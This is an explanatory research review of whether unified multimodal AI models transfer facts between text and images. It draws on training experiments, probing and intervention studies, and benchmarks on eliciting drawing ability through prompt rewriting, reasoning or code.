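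The ranking of the models is much less certain. The published proportions are consistent with a test of 30 pictures generated from names and 20 from attributes. If so, BLIP3o got six of the pictures from names right, BAGEL got three, and BAGEL with reasoning got 19. The gap between BLIP3o and BAGEL could be chance, but the improvement in BAGEL with reasoning is too large for that.

The second task also tests more than a change of modality. Language models that learn "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a failure called the reversal curse. Niu and colleagues checked in text that the models knew each named character's attributes, but they do not report checking whether the models could name a character from the attributes. If the models couldn't, they would have failed the portrait task even with perfect transfer between text and pictures. This could explain why reasoning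 in text helped so little here.

UniSandbox also includes tasks where the prompt contains all the information needed. For example, a model has to draw as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2. BAGEL got 7 percent of the easiest sums right when it drew directly and 60 percent when it reasoned first. With simple codes, where a letter stands for a number and the number for an animal, reasoning raised its scores from zero to between 46 and 75 percent. So BAGEL often doesn't carry out a reasoning step before drawing unless it writes the step down, even when the task doesn't depend on a recently taught fact.

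The researchers then tried to make the written step unnecessary. They had BAGEL reason and draw, kept the pictures that BAGEL itself judged correct, and trained it to produce those pictures without the reasoning. Its score without written reasoning rose from 7 to 29 percent on the easiest sums and from 0 to 69 percent on one-step codes. Training on longer codes from the start failed because BAGEL learned to draw the same object every time, although there were two possible answers. When the researchers trained it on short codes first and then on longer ones, its score on the longest codes, again without written reasoning, reached 27 percent. Training can therefore build some of the missing connection, at least for a narrow task.

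### Changing a fact the model already has

Teaching a model a new fact doesn't show what happens when a fact it already knows is changed. Wang and colleagues, who built GapEval, retrained models to swap the names of about 50 pairs of everyday objects, such as a microwave oven and a rice cooker. One kind of training taught the model to call a pictured microwave a rice cooker, and the other taught it to draw a rice cooker when asked for a microwave. They also taught models about 100 obscure landmarks, celebrities, animals and plants. From about 2,000 candidates, they kept only those that all the models had failed to recognize or draw.

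The swaps barely transferred between naming and drawing. Training OmniGen2 to rename pictures hardly changed what it drew, and training Show-o to draw the swapped objects hardly changed what it called them. Training on the obscure things had a small effect on the other task. Show-o also learned naming faster, reaching about 80 percent on the new names within a few thousand training steps, while its drawings took much longer to approach that level.

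Two features of the design weaken this evidence of separate knowledge. First, the naming task goes from a picture to a word and the drawing task from a word to a picture. A model that learns only one direction may fail at the other because of the reversal curse, as in UniSandbox's second task. Second, BAGEL lost the ability to draw when the researchers trained it only on naming, so they mixed in its standard training data, which may have reinforced the old pictures while it learned the new names.

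Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, avoided the change of direction and used far more facts. Their benchmark, UniKE, has 2,971 edits, such as changing the colour of an apple from red to blue. They used knowledge editing rather than training the models on examples. These methods find the weights involved in recalling a fact in text and alter them directly. The researchers then prompted the edited models for a picture of an apple without mentioning colour, and used a separate model to judge whether the apple was blue.

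The researchers report that editing changed up to about 92 percent of the text answers but at most 18.5 percent of the pictures. These two figures come from different combinations of model and editing method. The 18.5 percent comes from BLIP3o with a method called PMET, which together changed 76.3 percent of the text answers, so the gap is still very large, at 58 points. The gap appeared both for visible attributes such as colour (51 percent of text answers and 13 percent of pictures were right) and for relations such as where something is located (88 and 21 percent).

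Some of this gap may arise because the text test was easy to pass. An edit counted as successful in text if the first token of the new answer became the most likely continuation of one particular sentence. A model could pass this test but fail to give the new answer to a reworded question, in which case the picture might not change either. UniSandbox used a much stricter text check and still found little transfer, so an easy text test can't be the only cause.

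Reasoning in text first also improved the pictures here, for every combination of model and editing method, by up to 18.6 points. No combination started above 18.5 percent, so none can have ended above about 37 percent. Gao and colleagues think an edit can be strong enough to change the next word but too weak to change the picture, especially when the model has a well-established tendency to draw red apples. Such a tendency can't explain UniSandbox's results, because no model had drawn Kaelorix's favourite fruit before.

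Edits can also fail to carry over when the picture is part of the question rather than the answer. In *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal*, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts edited in one modality still held in questions that combined text and images, and found that existing editing methods had trouble with this.

### Which abilities feed which in pretraining

All of these experiments changed a finished model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which Meta published in August 2026, instead trained small models from scratch. The study kept training in one ability fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of another. It compared three abilities: language, answering in text about images, and drawing.

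More language training improved both image reading and drawing. More training on reading images improved drawing but slightly lowered the language scores, which the researchers attributed to the unusual style of image captions. More training on drawing had no clear effect on language or image reading.

These results measure general skill, and a model could get better at drawing without transferring any particular fact to its pictures. Han and colleagues therefore also used simple computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and similar objects. They removed one concept from one kind of training and kept it in the other. For example, yellow objects might appear in a model's captions and questions but never in its drawing practice. They compared that model with one trained without yellow objects in either.

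Knowledge of colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. A model that had only read about yellow drew it no better than one that had never come across it, and a model that had only drawn yellow could not answer questions about it. But models that had learned size, number and position only by answering questions drew them better than models with no exposure to them. Learning by drawing helped models slightly with questions about number and hardly at all with questions about size and position.

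A model can fail such a test and still have learned something useful. The researchers trained the models for 2,000 more steps with the missing colour or shape included. Models that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it much faster than those that had never encountered it, with an average accuracy 13 to 27 points higher during this training. Models that had read about a colour learned to draw it no faster, and those that had read about a shape learned to draw it only slightly faster.

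This fits the badge results in Knowledge Transfer Probing. When SenseNova-U1 had only drawn the badges, it did no better than guessing at their shapes in text, but after practice on some badges it could give the shapes of others. A test right after training may therefore miss knowledge that a model could learn to use with a little practice.

### Why some facts transfer better than others

Sharing weights between modalities is not enough for transfer. Janus-Pro stored everything it learned about the invented faces in its single shared backbone, but it could not describe them. Shared weights are not necessary for transfer from text to pictures either, as long as the model puts the fact into words. BAGEL has separate weights for text and drawing, yet it drew most of the facts taught in UniSandbox correctly when it could write before drawing.

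The choice of model still matters. SenseNova-U1 and BAGEL learned from the same pictures and written questions, but only SenseNova-U1 could then describe the badges it had not practised in text. BLIP3o did best at turning text into pictures in both UniSandbox and UniKE. It uses a set of extra positions, called queries, to collect information from the language model for the image generator, and Niu and colleagues think this works a little like reasoning before drawing. But these models also differ in size and training, so the experiments can't show which difference is responsible.

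The kind of fact mattered most clearly in Knowledge Transfer Probing. When the models could answer only in text, nearly all their gains were on facts with few possible values, such as two countries or five shapes. Scores on numbers and titles stayed at zero. Training on pictures may leave only a faint trace in text, enough to tip a choice between two countries but not to produce one number out of a hundred. GLM-Omni's success with flag stripes doesn't fit this explanation very well. Neither do the results on faces, where Janus-Pro had only four to six options for each attribute and still did little better than guessing, so if there is such a trace, some models don't have it or can't use it.

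It also matters whether the model is learning a fact about a new object or learning a new concept. The models in Knowledge Transfer Probing already knew what a triangle was and only had to learn which badge had that shape. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a model whose question training left out yellow had to learn what the word meant in that kind of task. This may be why badge shapes could transfer to text after some practice, while colours and shapes in the simple scenes did not transfer at all without direct training.

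The form of the question matters most. Facts transferred best when the model first expressed them in the modality where it had learned them and then worked from its own output. BAGEL wrote down the fruit before drawing it, and GLM-Omni drew the jersey before typing the number. A model can do this only if its design lets it switch modalities within one answer. Models did worst on questions that reversed the direction of the training, but those failures are weak evidence about modality unless the model can answer a text-only version of the reversed question.

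### How far fine-tuning resembles pretraining

The models learned most of these facts through fine-tuning on a few hundred invented items, and facts learned this way may behave differently from those learned in pretraining. Janus-Pro was trained on each face about 100 times, with only a name as the prompt. In pretraining, a famous person's face appears alongside biographies, captions and conversations, which give the model many chances to connect the picture with words. Experiments that use fine-tuning could therefore understate how often ordinary knowledge transfers between modalities.

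There is direct evidence that models retain knowledge added after pretraining less well. In the study of continual training, Wang and colleagues taught four unified models to draw 19 new visual concepts, one after another. By the end, the quality score for the first concept had fallen by 84 to 90 percent, while the models' ability to draw ordinary things had hardly changed. All 19 concepts shared one small set of added weights, so later ones could easily overwrite earlier ones. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to assume that a newly taught face is stored the same way as something learned in pretraining.

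ChatGPT's poor descriptions of film posters suggest that fine-tuning is not the whole explanation, since it presumably learned the posters in its main training. Han and colleagues also found little transfer from drawing to text in models they trained from scratch. But their models were small, with 2.3 billion weights, and they tested general skills and simple concepts, not facts about named people or things. None of these studies mixed invented facts into pretraining, with some only in pictures and others only in text, so it is still uncertain how well ordinary facts transfer.

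## What happens inside the network

The training experiments compared what models drew with what they wrote. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it. From these, they may be able to tell whether the model never encoded a fact, encoded it but didn't use it, or lost it while producing the answer.

### Hidden states, probes and interventions

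BAGEL's transformer has 28 layers. After each one, every position in the sequence has a new hidden state, which is a vector of 3,584 numbers. The model predicts the next word from the last position's hidden state after the final layer, so anything that influences the prediction has to reach that position by then.

A linear probe is a simple test for information in a hidden state. Researchers collect the hidden states for many inputs, such as photographs of cats and dogs, and fit a set of weights for each class:

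score for "cat" = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h values are the numbers in the hidden state, and the w values and b are the probe's parameters. The probe predicts the class with the highest score. If the probe classifies new photographs correctly, the hidden states contain information that distinguishes cats from dogs. *Line of Sight* (2025) applies such probes to vision-language models, after averaging the hidden states over all the positions of an image.

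A probe may find information that the model doesn't use, because the probe has its own weights and the model's later layers may not use the parts of the hidden state it relies on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example from text-only models. In one test with about 50 possible answers, researchers trained a probe on final-layer hidden states from questions the model had answered wrongly. The probe found the right answer 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for guessing.

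A failed probe doesn't show that information is missing either. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists the five visual attributes where probes trailed the model by the most. The model got at least 93 percent right on each, and the probes at most 67 percent. Three of the attributes concerned a small part of a person, such as the hair, so averaging over many positions may have diluted the detail.

An intervention tests more directly whether the model uses a piece of information. Researchers change a hidden state while the model runs, for instance by adding a vector to it, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the later layers depend on what they changed. But a large artificial change can have effects that never occur in normal use.

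### Objects taught by drawing or by captioning

In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined training with interventions to trace how BAGEL processes new objects. They gave each of 56 computer-made 3D objects an invented name, such as "brindolt", and produced 60 training pictures of it from different angles. They divided the objects into seven groups of eight and trained BAGEL on one group at a time.

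In one set of runs, BAGEL trained on drawing the objects from their names but not on naming them. In another, it trained on captioning pictures of the objects but not on drawing them. Any improvement on the untrained task must have transferred through the network from the trained one. The table shows the average percentages for all 56 objects.

| | Picks the right name from four | Draws the right object |
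|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Before training | 24.3 | 3.9 |
| Trained to draw | 52.0 | 65.3 |
| Trained to caption | 98.9 | 36.0 |

A separate image-recognition network judged the drawings by finding which of 24 objects each one resembled most.

Both kinds of training helped with the other task. Qiu and colleagues express this as a transfer rate, which compares the improvement with what direct training achieves:

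transfer rate = (accuracy after training on the other task − accuracy before training) / (accuracy after direct training − accuracy before training)

The averages in the table give a transfer rate of (52.0 − 24.3) / (98.9 − 24.3) = 0.37 from drawing to naming and (36.0 − 3.9) / (65.3 − 3.9) = 0.52 from captioning to drawing. The published rates differ slightly, at 0.36 and 0.54, probably because of how the researchers averaged the groups. Captioning seems to transfer better, but the uncertainty range for the difference runs from −0.05 to +0.40, so there may be no difference.

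### Matching a name and producing it

The two kinds of training differed more clearly in what sort of naming they taught. Picking the right answer from a list is matching, and supplying it with no candidates in view is production. To test production, the researchers gave BAGEL a picture followed by "This is a" and compared the probabilities of eight names as the next words. None of the names appeared in the prompt. They ran this test on one group of eight objects, with these percentages:

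| | Matching (guessing: 25) | Production (guessing: 12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| Trained to draw | 60.0 | 14.1 |
| Trained to caption | 100.0 | 93.8 |

Learning to draw the objects more than doubled BAGEL's matching score in this group but did not improve production. When the models could name the objects freely, BAGEL gave the invented name for every object after caption training and for none after drawing training.

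The difference makes sense given what BAGEL practises in each kind of training. To draw a brindolt, it has to respond correctly when it reads the word. A matching question contains the word, so BAGEL can read it and compare it with the picture. A production question requires BAGEL to write the word, which it never practised in the drawing training.

BAGEL learned to go from a name to a picture and was then tested on going from a picture to a name, so this test changes the direction of the task as well as the modality. Text-only models also have trouble with such reversals. But a reversal doesn't always prevent transfer. After caption training, in which BAGEL learned to go from a picture to a name, it still drew 36 percent of the objects correctly when given their names.

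The difference between matching and production also affects how to compare the training experiments. Li and colleagues found that models could only partly use facts taught through pictures when answering text questions. Their questions did not list the possible answers, so the test was closer to production, and a multiple-choice version might have given higher scores.

### Which weights carry the link

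Captioning uses only BAGEL's text weights. Drawing uses both its text weights and its drawing weights, because the text weights process the prompt.

When Qiu and colleagues trained only the drawing weights, BAGEL drew 10 percent of the objects in one group correctly. When they gave the text weights the same amount of training, it drew 77 percent correctly. The link between a name and an object therefore had to be in the text weights, which both tasks use.

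Even there, the link did not always help with both tasks. When the researchers limited the caption training to the attention part of each layer, which moves information between positions, BAGEL matched 98.4 percent of the names but drew only 7.8 percent of the objects correctly. When they limited it to the feed-forward part, the figures were 99.1 and 33.9 percent.

Qiu and colleagues think that the attention part of the network learned a shortcut from the picture's positions in the input to the name. A drawing request contains no picture, so the shortcut is useless there. Only the naming task could use the link, even though the weights that held it run during both tasks.

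### Why the layer matters

The researchers then created links without any training, by editing hidden states. They did this one layer at a time to find out where a link has to be for BAGEL to draw the object:

1. They showed BAGEL eight pictures of an object and averaged the hidden states at the chosen layer to get a picture vector.
2. They averaged the hidden states at the positions of the object's name to get a name vector.
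3. From each vector they subtracted the average for all eight objects in the group. This left only what distinguished that picture or name from the others.
4. They turned the name's difference to point in the same direction as the picture's difference, but kept its original length.

In short,

new name vector = average name vector + (length of the name's difference) × (direction of the picture's difference)

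With only two numbers in each vector, a name's difference might be (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the picture's difference pointed in the direction (1, 0), the name's new difference would be (5, 0).

BAGEL then drew a picture from a prompt containing the name. For comparison, the researchers trained small added weights to align names with pictures at a given layer. The table shows the percentage of drawings that were correct.

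| Layer (0 to 27) | Edited hidden state | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.3 | not tested |
| 3 | 52.8 | 60.2 |
| 7 | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| 10 | 36.6 | 80.0 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 80.8 |
| 21 | 3.3 | 35.2 |
| 27 | 3.9 | 11.5 |

An edit at layer 7 worked well, but the same kind of edit at layer 14 had no effect. Apparently, the first half of BAGEL's network determines how a name affects the drawing, so a link that appears later doesn't change the drawing. The edit also worked less well at layer 0, perhaps because the network hadn't yet processed the name enough to use the change.

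Training worked at deeper layers than editing did. This may be because training a name to match its picture at layer 14 can also change earlier layers, whereas an edit at layer 14 leaves them unchanged.

The effect of the edits also depended on their content, so they did more than disturb the network. When the researchers gave each name in one group the picture vector of another object, none of the drawings matched the named object.

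In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), researchers copied the hidden states of images from early layers into late ones, and the models' output stayed about the same or improved. Doing the same with text ruined the output. They conclude that image hidden states are usable from early on, while text hidden states need processing layer by layer. Another possibility is that the models had already taken what they needed from the image, so changing its hidden states in the late layers made little difference.

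Training BAGEL at layer 14 to align names with pictures did not help it produce the names. After the training, it matched 89.8 percent of the names when choosing from a list and drew 80.8 percent of the named objects correctly. But in the group where the researchers tested whether it could produce the names itself, it scored 12.5 percent, the same as guessing.

### A common format

Qiu and colleagues tried the same edit on three other models, including a small version of Janus-Pro. Each percentage of correct drawings in the table comes from the layer where the edit worked best.

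| Model | How it reads pictures | Before the edit | Name edited towards a picture | Name edited towards a real word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Encoder trained to capture content | 3.6 | 58.4 | not tested |
| Janus-Pro | Encoder trained to capture content | 5.2 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Codebook of image patches | 10.4 | 16.7 | 65.6 |
| OmniDiffusion | Codebook of image patches | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

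The last column is a check on the method. The researchers edited an invented name towards the hidden state of a real word, such as "elephant", and counted how often the model drew the right thing. This worked on Lumina-DiMOO and OmniDiffusion, where editing towards the hidden state of a picture had failed.

The researchers attribute this to how the models read pictures. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use encoders that record what a picture shows, which is also what a word conveys. The other two models break a picture into tokens that record how each small patch looks. These tokens can reproduce an elephant in detail without identifying it as an elephant. Using one vocabulary for both text and images did not help Lumina-DiMOO.

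Sharing more weights did not lead to more transfer. By the researchers' count, BAGEL uses 50 percent of its backbone weights for both tasks, and Janus-Pro uses 87 percent. In a test with 12 objects, the transfer rate from drawing to naming was 0.54 for BAGEL and 0.29 for Janus-Pro. From captioning to drawing, it was 0.92 for BAGEL and 0.47 for Janus-Pro.

But the four models also differ in size, in the language models they are built on and in how they generate images, and any of these differences could contribute to the results. To isolate the effect of the format, someone would have to train the same model twice with different image encoders. A common format also isn't enough for every kind of question. Janus-Pro has one, yet it did little better than guessing when Aerni and colleagues asked it in text about faces it had learned to generate.

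### Where answers to sounds and pictures separate

Cho and Park looked for the point at which the form of a question changes the answer. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma-4-E4B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on XModBench questions in which a model gets either a recording or a picture and chooses from the same four written options, A to D. On 465 spatial questions, the models gave different answers to the recording and the picture 54 to 70 percent of the time. On 1,350 questions of another type, the range was 23 to 61 percent.

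Cho and Park trained a linear probe to predict the model's own choice, whether right or wrong, from the hidden state at the position where the model is about to output its answer letter. The probe computes one score for each of the four letters. Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change its prediction, so only three independent directions in the hidden state matter. These directions make up what Cho and Park call the answer subspace. In the final layer, the probe identified the model's letter in 94 to nearly 100 percent of cases. When they shuffled the options, it identified the model's new choice at least 95 percent of the time.

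Cho and Park then removed these three directions and trained another probe on what was left. Given the hidden states for both the sound and the picture, the probe predicted whether the two answers would differ with 66 to 73 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nearly all of that accuracy came from two directions. These did not simply distinguish sound from pictures, but they may partly reflect how difficult or ambiguous a question is, as Cho and Park acknowledge.

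A probe that used only the answer subspace was worse at predicting disagreement, with 50 to 65 percent accuracy. The subspace still contains the information, since someone could read both letters from it and compare them. But a linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't check in general whether two letters are the same.

The interventions produced a clearer difference. Cho and Park shifted the hidden state along different directions and counted how often the model changed its answer letter. They measured each shift in standard deviations, which reflect how much hidden states normally vary along that direction. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, as ranges across the three models and two question types.

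| Directions shifted | By 2 | By 10 | By 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer subspace | 2–11 | 17–81 | 83–100 |
| The two that predict disagreement | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–5 |
| Two random ones | 0–1 | 0–2 | 1–9 |

Shifting the two directions that predict disagreement had no more effect than shifting random ones, so a probe can find information that does not control the answer. Shifts in the answer subspace did change answers, although a shift of 40 standard deviations is far outside the normal range. But at an earlier layer, before a probe could reliably identify the answer, even the largest shift changed at most 3 answers in 100.

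Cho and Park could also create disagreement. They took questions where the sound and the picture had led to the same answer, and applied the largest shift to only one of the two. The answers then differed in 77 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 25 percent when they shifted both. But this result is almost true by definition, because moving one of two identical answers to another letter makes them different.

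The study therefore shows where a disagreement becomes visible, but not how it starts. If a model recognizes an instrument in a photograph but misidentifies it from its sound, the two hidden states will end up in different parts of the answer subspace. The mistake, however, will have happened much earlier, possibly in the audio encoder.

### Similar hidden states and consistent answers

Van Sprang and colleagues looked for an explanation by checking whether models that represent words and pictures similarly also answer more consistently on REST, their test with typed questions and images of text.

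They took 1,000 photographs with a one-word or short label for each, and also made images of the written labels. For each item they averaged the hidden states over its positions and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (p · w) / (|p| × |w|)

Here p is the vector for the photograph and w is the vector for the word. A photograph counted as a match if its own label was the most similar of the 1,000 words. A model's score was the share of photographs that matched at its best-scoring layer.

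Models with higher scores tended to be more consistent on REST, and the same was true for the images of written labels. But only 11 of the 15 models in REST were open enough to analyze, and they ranged from very weak to strong. Better training could improve both a model's consistency and its ability to match words with pictures, without either causing the other. Van Sprang and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether making the hidden states more similar would make the answers more consistent.

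A comparable test for drawing by Qiu and colleagues is a reason for caution. They scored how closely the names' hidden states matched those of the right objects. Across 36 training set-ups, this score predicted transfer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68. But when they trained a model to match names and objects after the last layer, the score rose from 0.58 to a perfect 1, while the share of correct drawings fell from 56 to 49 percent. REST's analysis takes the best layer for each model, so it can't show whether the similarity occurs at a layer where the model could use it.

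### Details that the reading side misses

Some information may never reach the backbone. *What Generation Knows* compared the drawing and reading sides of six models on 2,084 pairs of pictures that differed in one small way, such as an object's colour or the number of objects. For each pair, the researchers also made a control picture by altering the same area by the same amount without changing the content, for example by changing the lighting.

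A response counted as strong if the real change affected a representation more than twice as much as the control did. The drawing side alone responded strongly much more often than the reading side alone. It did so most often for changes to an object's attributes (36 percent of cases) and least often for changes to the relations between objects (21 percent).

These representations come mostly from the image encoders, before the backbone has processed them. The result is therefore about what each encoder preserves, not about facts stored in the model.

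The researchers then gave the reading side access to the missing detail by compressing the drawing side's representation into 256 vectors that the text positions could use in every layer. On five benchmarks, BAGEL averaged 59.6 percent with this addition and 53.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. For Janus-Pro, the averages were 48.5 and 44.9 percent. The addition also brought extra weights and training on a million images, which may account for part of the gain.

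A model can miss a detail that its image encoder captured. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined three models that had trouble giving the coordinates of points in a chart. A probe could read the positions from the image encoder with 100 percent accuracy, but probes did worse on the language model's layers. Some of the information may get lost when the encoder passes it to the language model, which may also convert it into a form that a linear probe can't read.

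Learning to draw might enrich the representations a model uses to read images. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports this effect based on probes, and also reports that learning to read images brings visual and language representations closer together. But richer representations don't guarantee better answers. In pretraining experiments by Han and colleagues, more practice at drawing had no clear effect on how well models answered questions about images.

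### Concepts shared by text and drawings

Models can also draw using only text. They can arrange keyboard characters into a picture, such as a face (ASCII art), or write SVG code, which lists shapes with their positions and colours. In *Circuits Updates*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked at how Anthropic's Claude models represent such drawings.

Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature was active for the eyes in an ASCII face, for the circles that represent eyes in SVG code, and for descriptions of eyes in several languages. An @ sign activated this feature only after earlier lines had established a face, and a circle activated it only after another circle had formed the head.

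To test whether such features also affect drawing, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar one. They had found a "say smile" feature by looking at ordinary sentences. Turning it down produced a frown, or a straight mouth when the change was smaller. Turning up a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

Features that make a model more likely to output a concept changed the drawings more effectively than features that respond to the concept in the input. This resembles the difference between producing and matching in BAGEL, where being able to recognize a name did not make the model able to write it.

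This preliminary work covers only drawings made of text, which Claude read and wrote with the same tokens and weights it uses for prose. The results show that a language model can use the same concept to describe and draw an eye, but they do not show whether a model that draws in pixels does so.

### Separate storage, poor access or loss

Wang and colleagues concluded from GapEval's naming and drawing experiments that knowledge in unified models is largely decoupled. The work on BAGEL's internals supports this only weakly. Its drawing weights could hardly learn a new object by themselves, and links in its text weights partly served both naming and drawing. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model with stronger drawing weights might store knowledge there that its text weights can't access. BAGEL may also have stored visual details in its drawing weights during pretraining, which used far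 more pictures.

The evidence better supports the explanation that the modalities share a store of knowledge but have poor access to it, at least for new objects and names. In BAGEL, a link stored in shared weights could work for naming but fail for drawing, and moving a link to an earlier layer made it usable. Gao and colleagues found that edited facts appeared in pictures more often after the model reasoned in writing, which also fits this explanation.

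Poor access can also affect questions about a picture. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested two Qwen models on pictures altered to show an unusual number of some familiar feature. The models often gave the usual number instead of the one shown. In 50 percent of the smaller model's mistakes of this kind and 62 percent of the larger model's, a probe at at least one middle layer gave the correct number a probability above one half. The usual number became dominant in later layers. The information had got past the encoder, though the probes alone can't show that the models ever used it.

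Information loss in the encoder best explains cases where the reading side barely responds to a visible change. It probably also explains some disagreements between sounds and pictures, but Cho and Park did not test how well the models recognized the sounds.

The last steps of drawing are the least studied. Qiu and colleagues judged whether BAGEL drew the right object, not whether it could write a word correctly in the image, and the Claude drawings never passed through an image decoder. Errors like "FEORDA" could arise when the model chooses the picture tokens or when the decoder turns them into pixels, and none of these experiments can show which.

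## What the inconsistency means for capability elicitation

Even when nobody can find the source of an error inside a network, an evaluator can change how the model receives the question or gives the answer, and see whether the error goes away. This is part of capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If a model knows something in text but gets it wrong in a picture, anyone who tests only pictures will underestimate it. But trying many procedures and counting every success can overestimate the model, because some successes will be luck and some may come from a second model that helped with the task.

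### Having another model rewrite the prompt

The benchmark *GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, has 801 prompts chosen because they are hard for image models. One is for a picture of 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture counts towards the strict score only if it meets every requirement. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score more than doubled when the text model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote these prompts.

The researchers also ran the original prompts a second time, and had Sol draw the pictures itself by writing code. The table gives the strict scores, in percent, for six of the nine task types.

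| Type of task | GPT-Image-2.5 | Second run | Prompts rewritten by Sol | Sol drawing by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden calculation (the dice) | 6.5 | 10.4 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text in the picture | 30.4 | 25.6 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Physics | 8.1 | 10.8 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Quantities and measurements | 13.2 | 12.7 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Notation, such as sheet music | 20.5 | 13.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Space and perspective | 18.4 | 16.5 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
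| **All nine types** | **14.9** | **14.2** | **33.0** | **37.5** |

The calculation tasks improved most. Sol presumably worked out which numbers the dice should show and put them in the prompt, which left the image model with an ordinary drawing task. Sol did about equally well on these tasks when it drew the images with code. PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialised rewriting model, brought the calculation score to only 15.2 percent and the total to 15.1 percent. The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether the rewriter can solve the problem.

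GPT-Image-2.5 could draw the dice, although the first test hadn't shown this. The arithmetic probably came from Sol, so the higher score isn't evidence that GPT-Image-2.5 can add.

Rewriting the prompts did not help with space and perspective. The score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent, though this may be chance, since rerunning the same prompts changed the notation score by 7 points. When Sol drew the spatial tasks with code, it scored 28.2 percent, so it could lay out more of these scenes than the image model drew from its prompts. A written description leaves more for the image model to get wrong than code, which sets every position with coordinates.

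The choice of prompts probably exaggerates these gains. The researchers kept prompts on which five image models, including two of GPT-Image-2.5's predecessors, did badly, but they did not filter out prompts that were hard to draw with code. With ordinary requests, rewriting would probably help less and code would probably have less of an advantage.

### Having a model reason before it draws

If one model does both the rewriting and the drawing, any improvement comes from that model. *UReason* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) tested this with eight open models that can reason in text before they draw. The prompts describe the picture only indirectly. In some, the model has to follow a story in which quantities change and draw the final number of objects. In others, it has to work out certain letters of a word and write only those. The table shows the percentage of pictures that BAGEL got right on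 a set of 500 prompts.

| How BAGEL drew | All tasks | Arithmetic | Spatial | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the prompt | 6.6 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| After reasoning, with all the text still in view | 17.8 | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| From its own final prompt alone | 62.6 | 51 | 58 | 86 |

For the last row, BAGEL reasoned as before and finished by writing a new prompt describing the intended picture. The researchers then had BAGEL draw from this prompt alone. BAGEL had no outside help, so it already had the ability to solve most of these tasks. An evaluator who switched on its reasoning mode but skipped this step would have reported only 17.8 percent.

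An automatic grader judged BAGEL's reasoning to be right 93.4 percent of the time. When Yang and colleagues gave it human-verified correct prompts, it drew 69.6 percent of the pictures correctly. If errors in reasoning and drawing are unrelated, BAGEL should get both right on 0.934 × 0.696 = 65 percent of the prompts, close to the 62.6 percent it achieved. Most of its failures were therefore probably in the drawing.

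The earlier text seems to have interfered with BAGEL's drawing. A story about changing quantities contains several numbers, and only the last one belongs in the picture. BAGEL's attention to the intermediate reasoning was more than half its attention to the final prompt. Length alone mattered much less, since repeating the final prompt eight times lowered the score only to 56.6 percent. When the researchers kept the final prompt the same but put the reasoning back in front of it, the pictures got worse. This fits the GIR-Bench example in which BAGEL drew the phrase "I Have a Dream" only after it received its own new prompt as a fresh request.

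The other seven models also did best when they drew from their final prompt alone, although the weakest reached only 14.4 percent.

Reasoning before drawing can also make a model's pictures worse. *ROVER* (Liang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to score pictures from 0 to 100 on how well they showed the right result. BAGEL's average score rose from 40.5 to 52.7 when it reasoned first, but its score on logic and maths fell from 27.1 to 20.8. In that category, its pictures often did not match its reasoning.

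Liang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite prompts for a separate image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, and found that the pictures got worse. They concluded that combining separate models cannot replace reasoning inside a unified one. But the scores that fell only measured image quality and whether the rest of the picture stayed unchanged, so the edits could still have been more accurate. Sol's success with GPT-Image-2.5 is also evidence against such a general conclusion.

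Results from commercial systems are harder to interpret because these systems combine several kinds of help. The thinking mode in ChatGPT Images 2.0 both reasons and searches the web, according to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026). If it correctly draws something that the standard mode gets wrong, the improvement could come from better planning or from a fact it found online. An evaluator who wants to know what the model has learned would have to turn search off.

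*RS-Gen* (Bian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built around open image models. Separate components interpret the request, search for missing facts, and check and correct the picture. The system raised Qwen-Image's score on the WISE_Verified benchmark by 0.313 without retraining. It can look up a car that came out after Qwen-Image was trained, so the system's score does not measure what Qwen-Image knows.

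### Drawing by writing code

In *GenOlympiad*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a strict score of 40.5 percent when it drew with code, compared with 23.9 percent for the best image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro. Astra's pictures were less attractive, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

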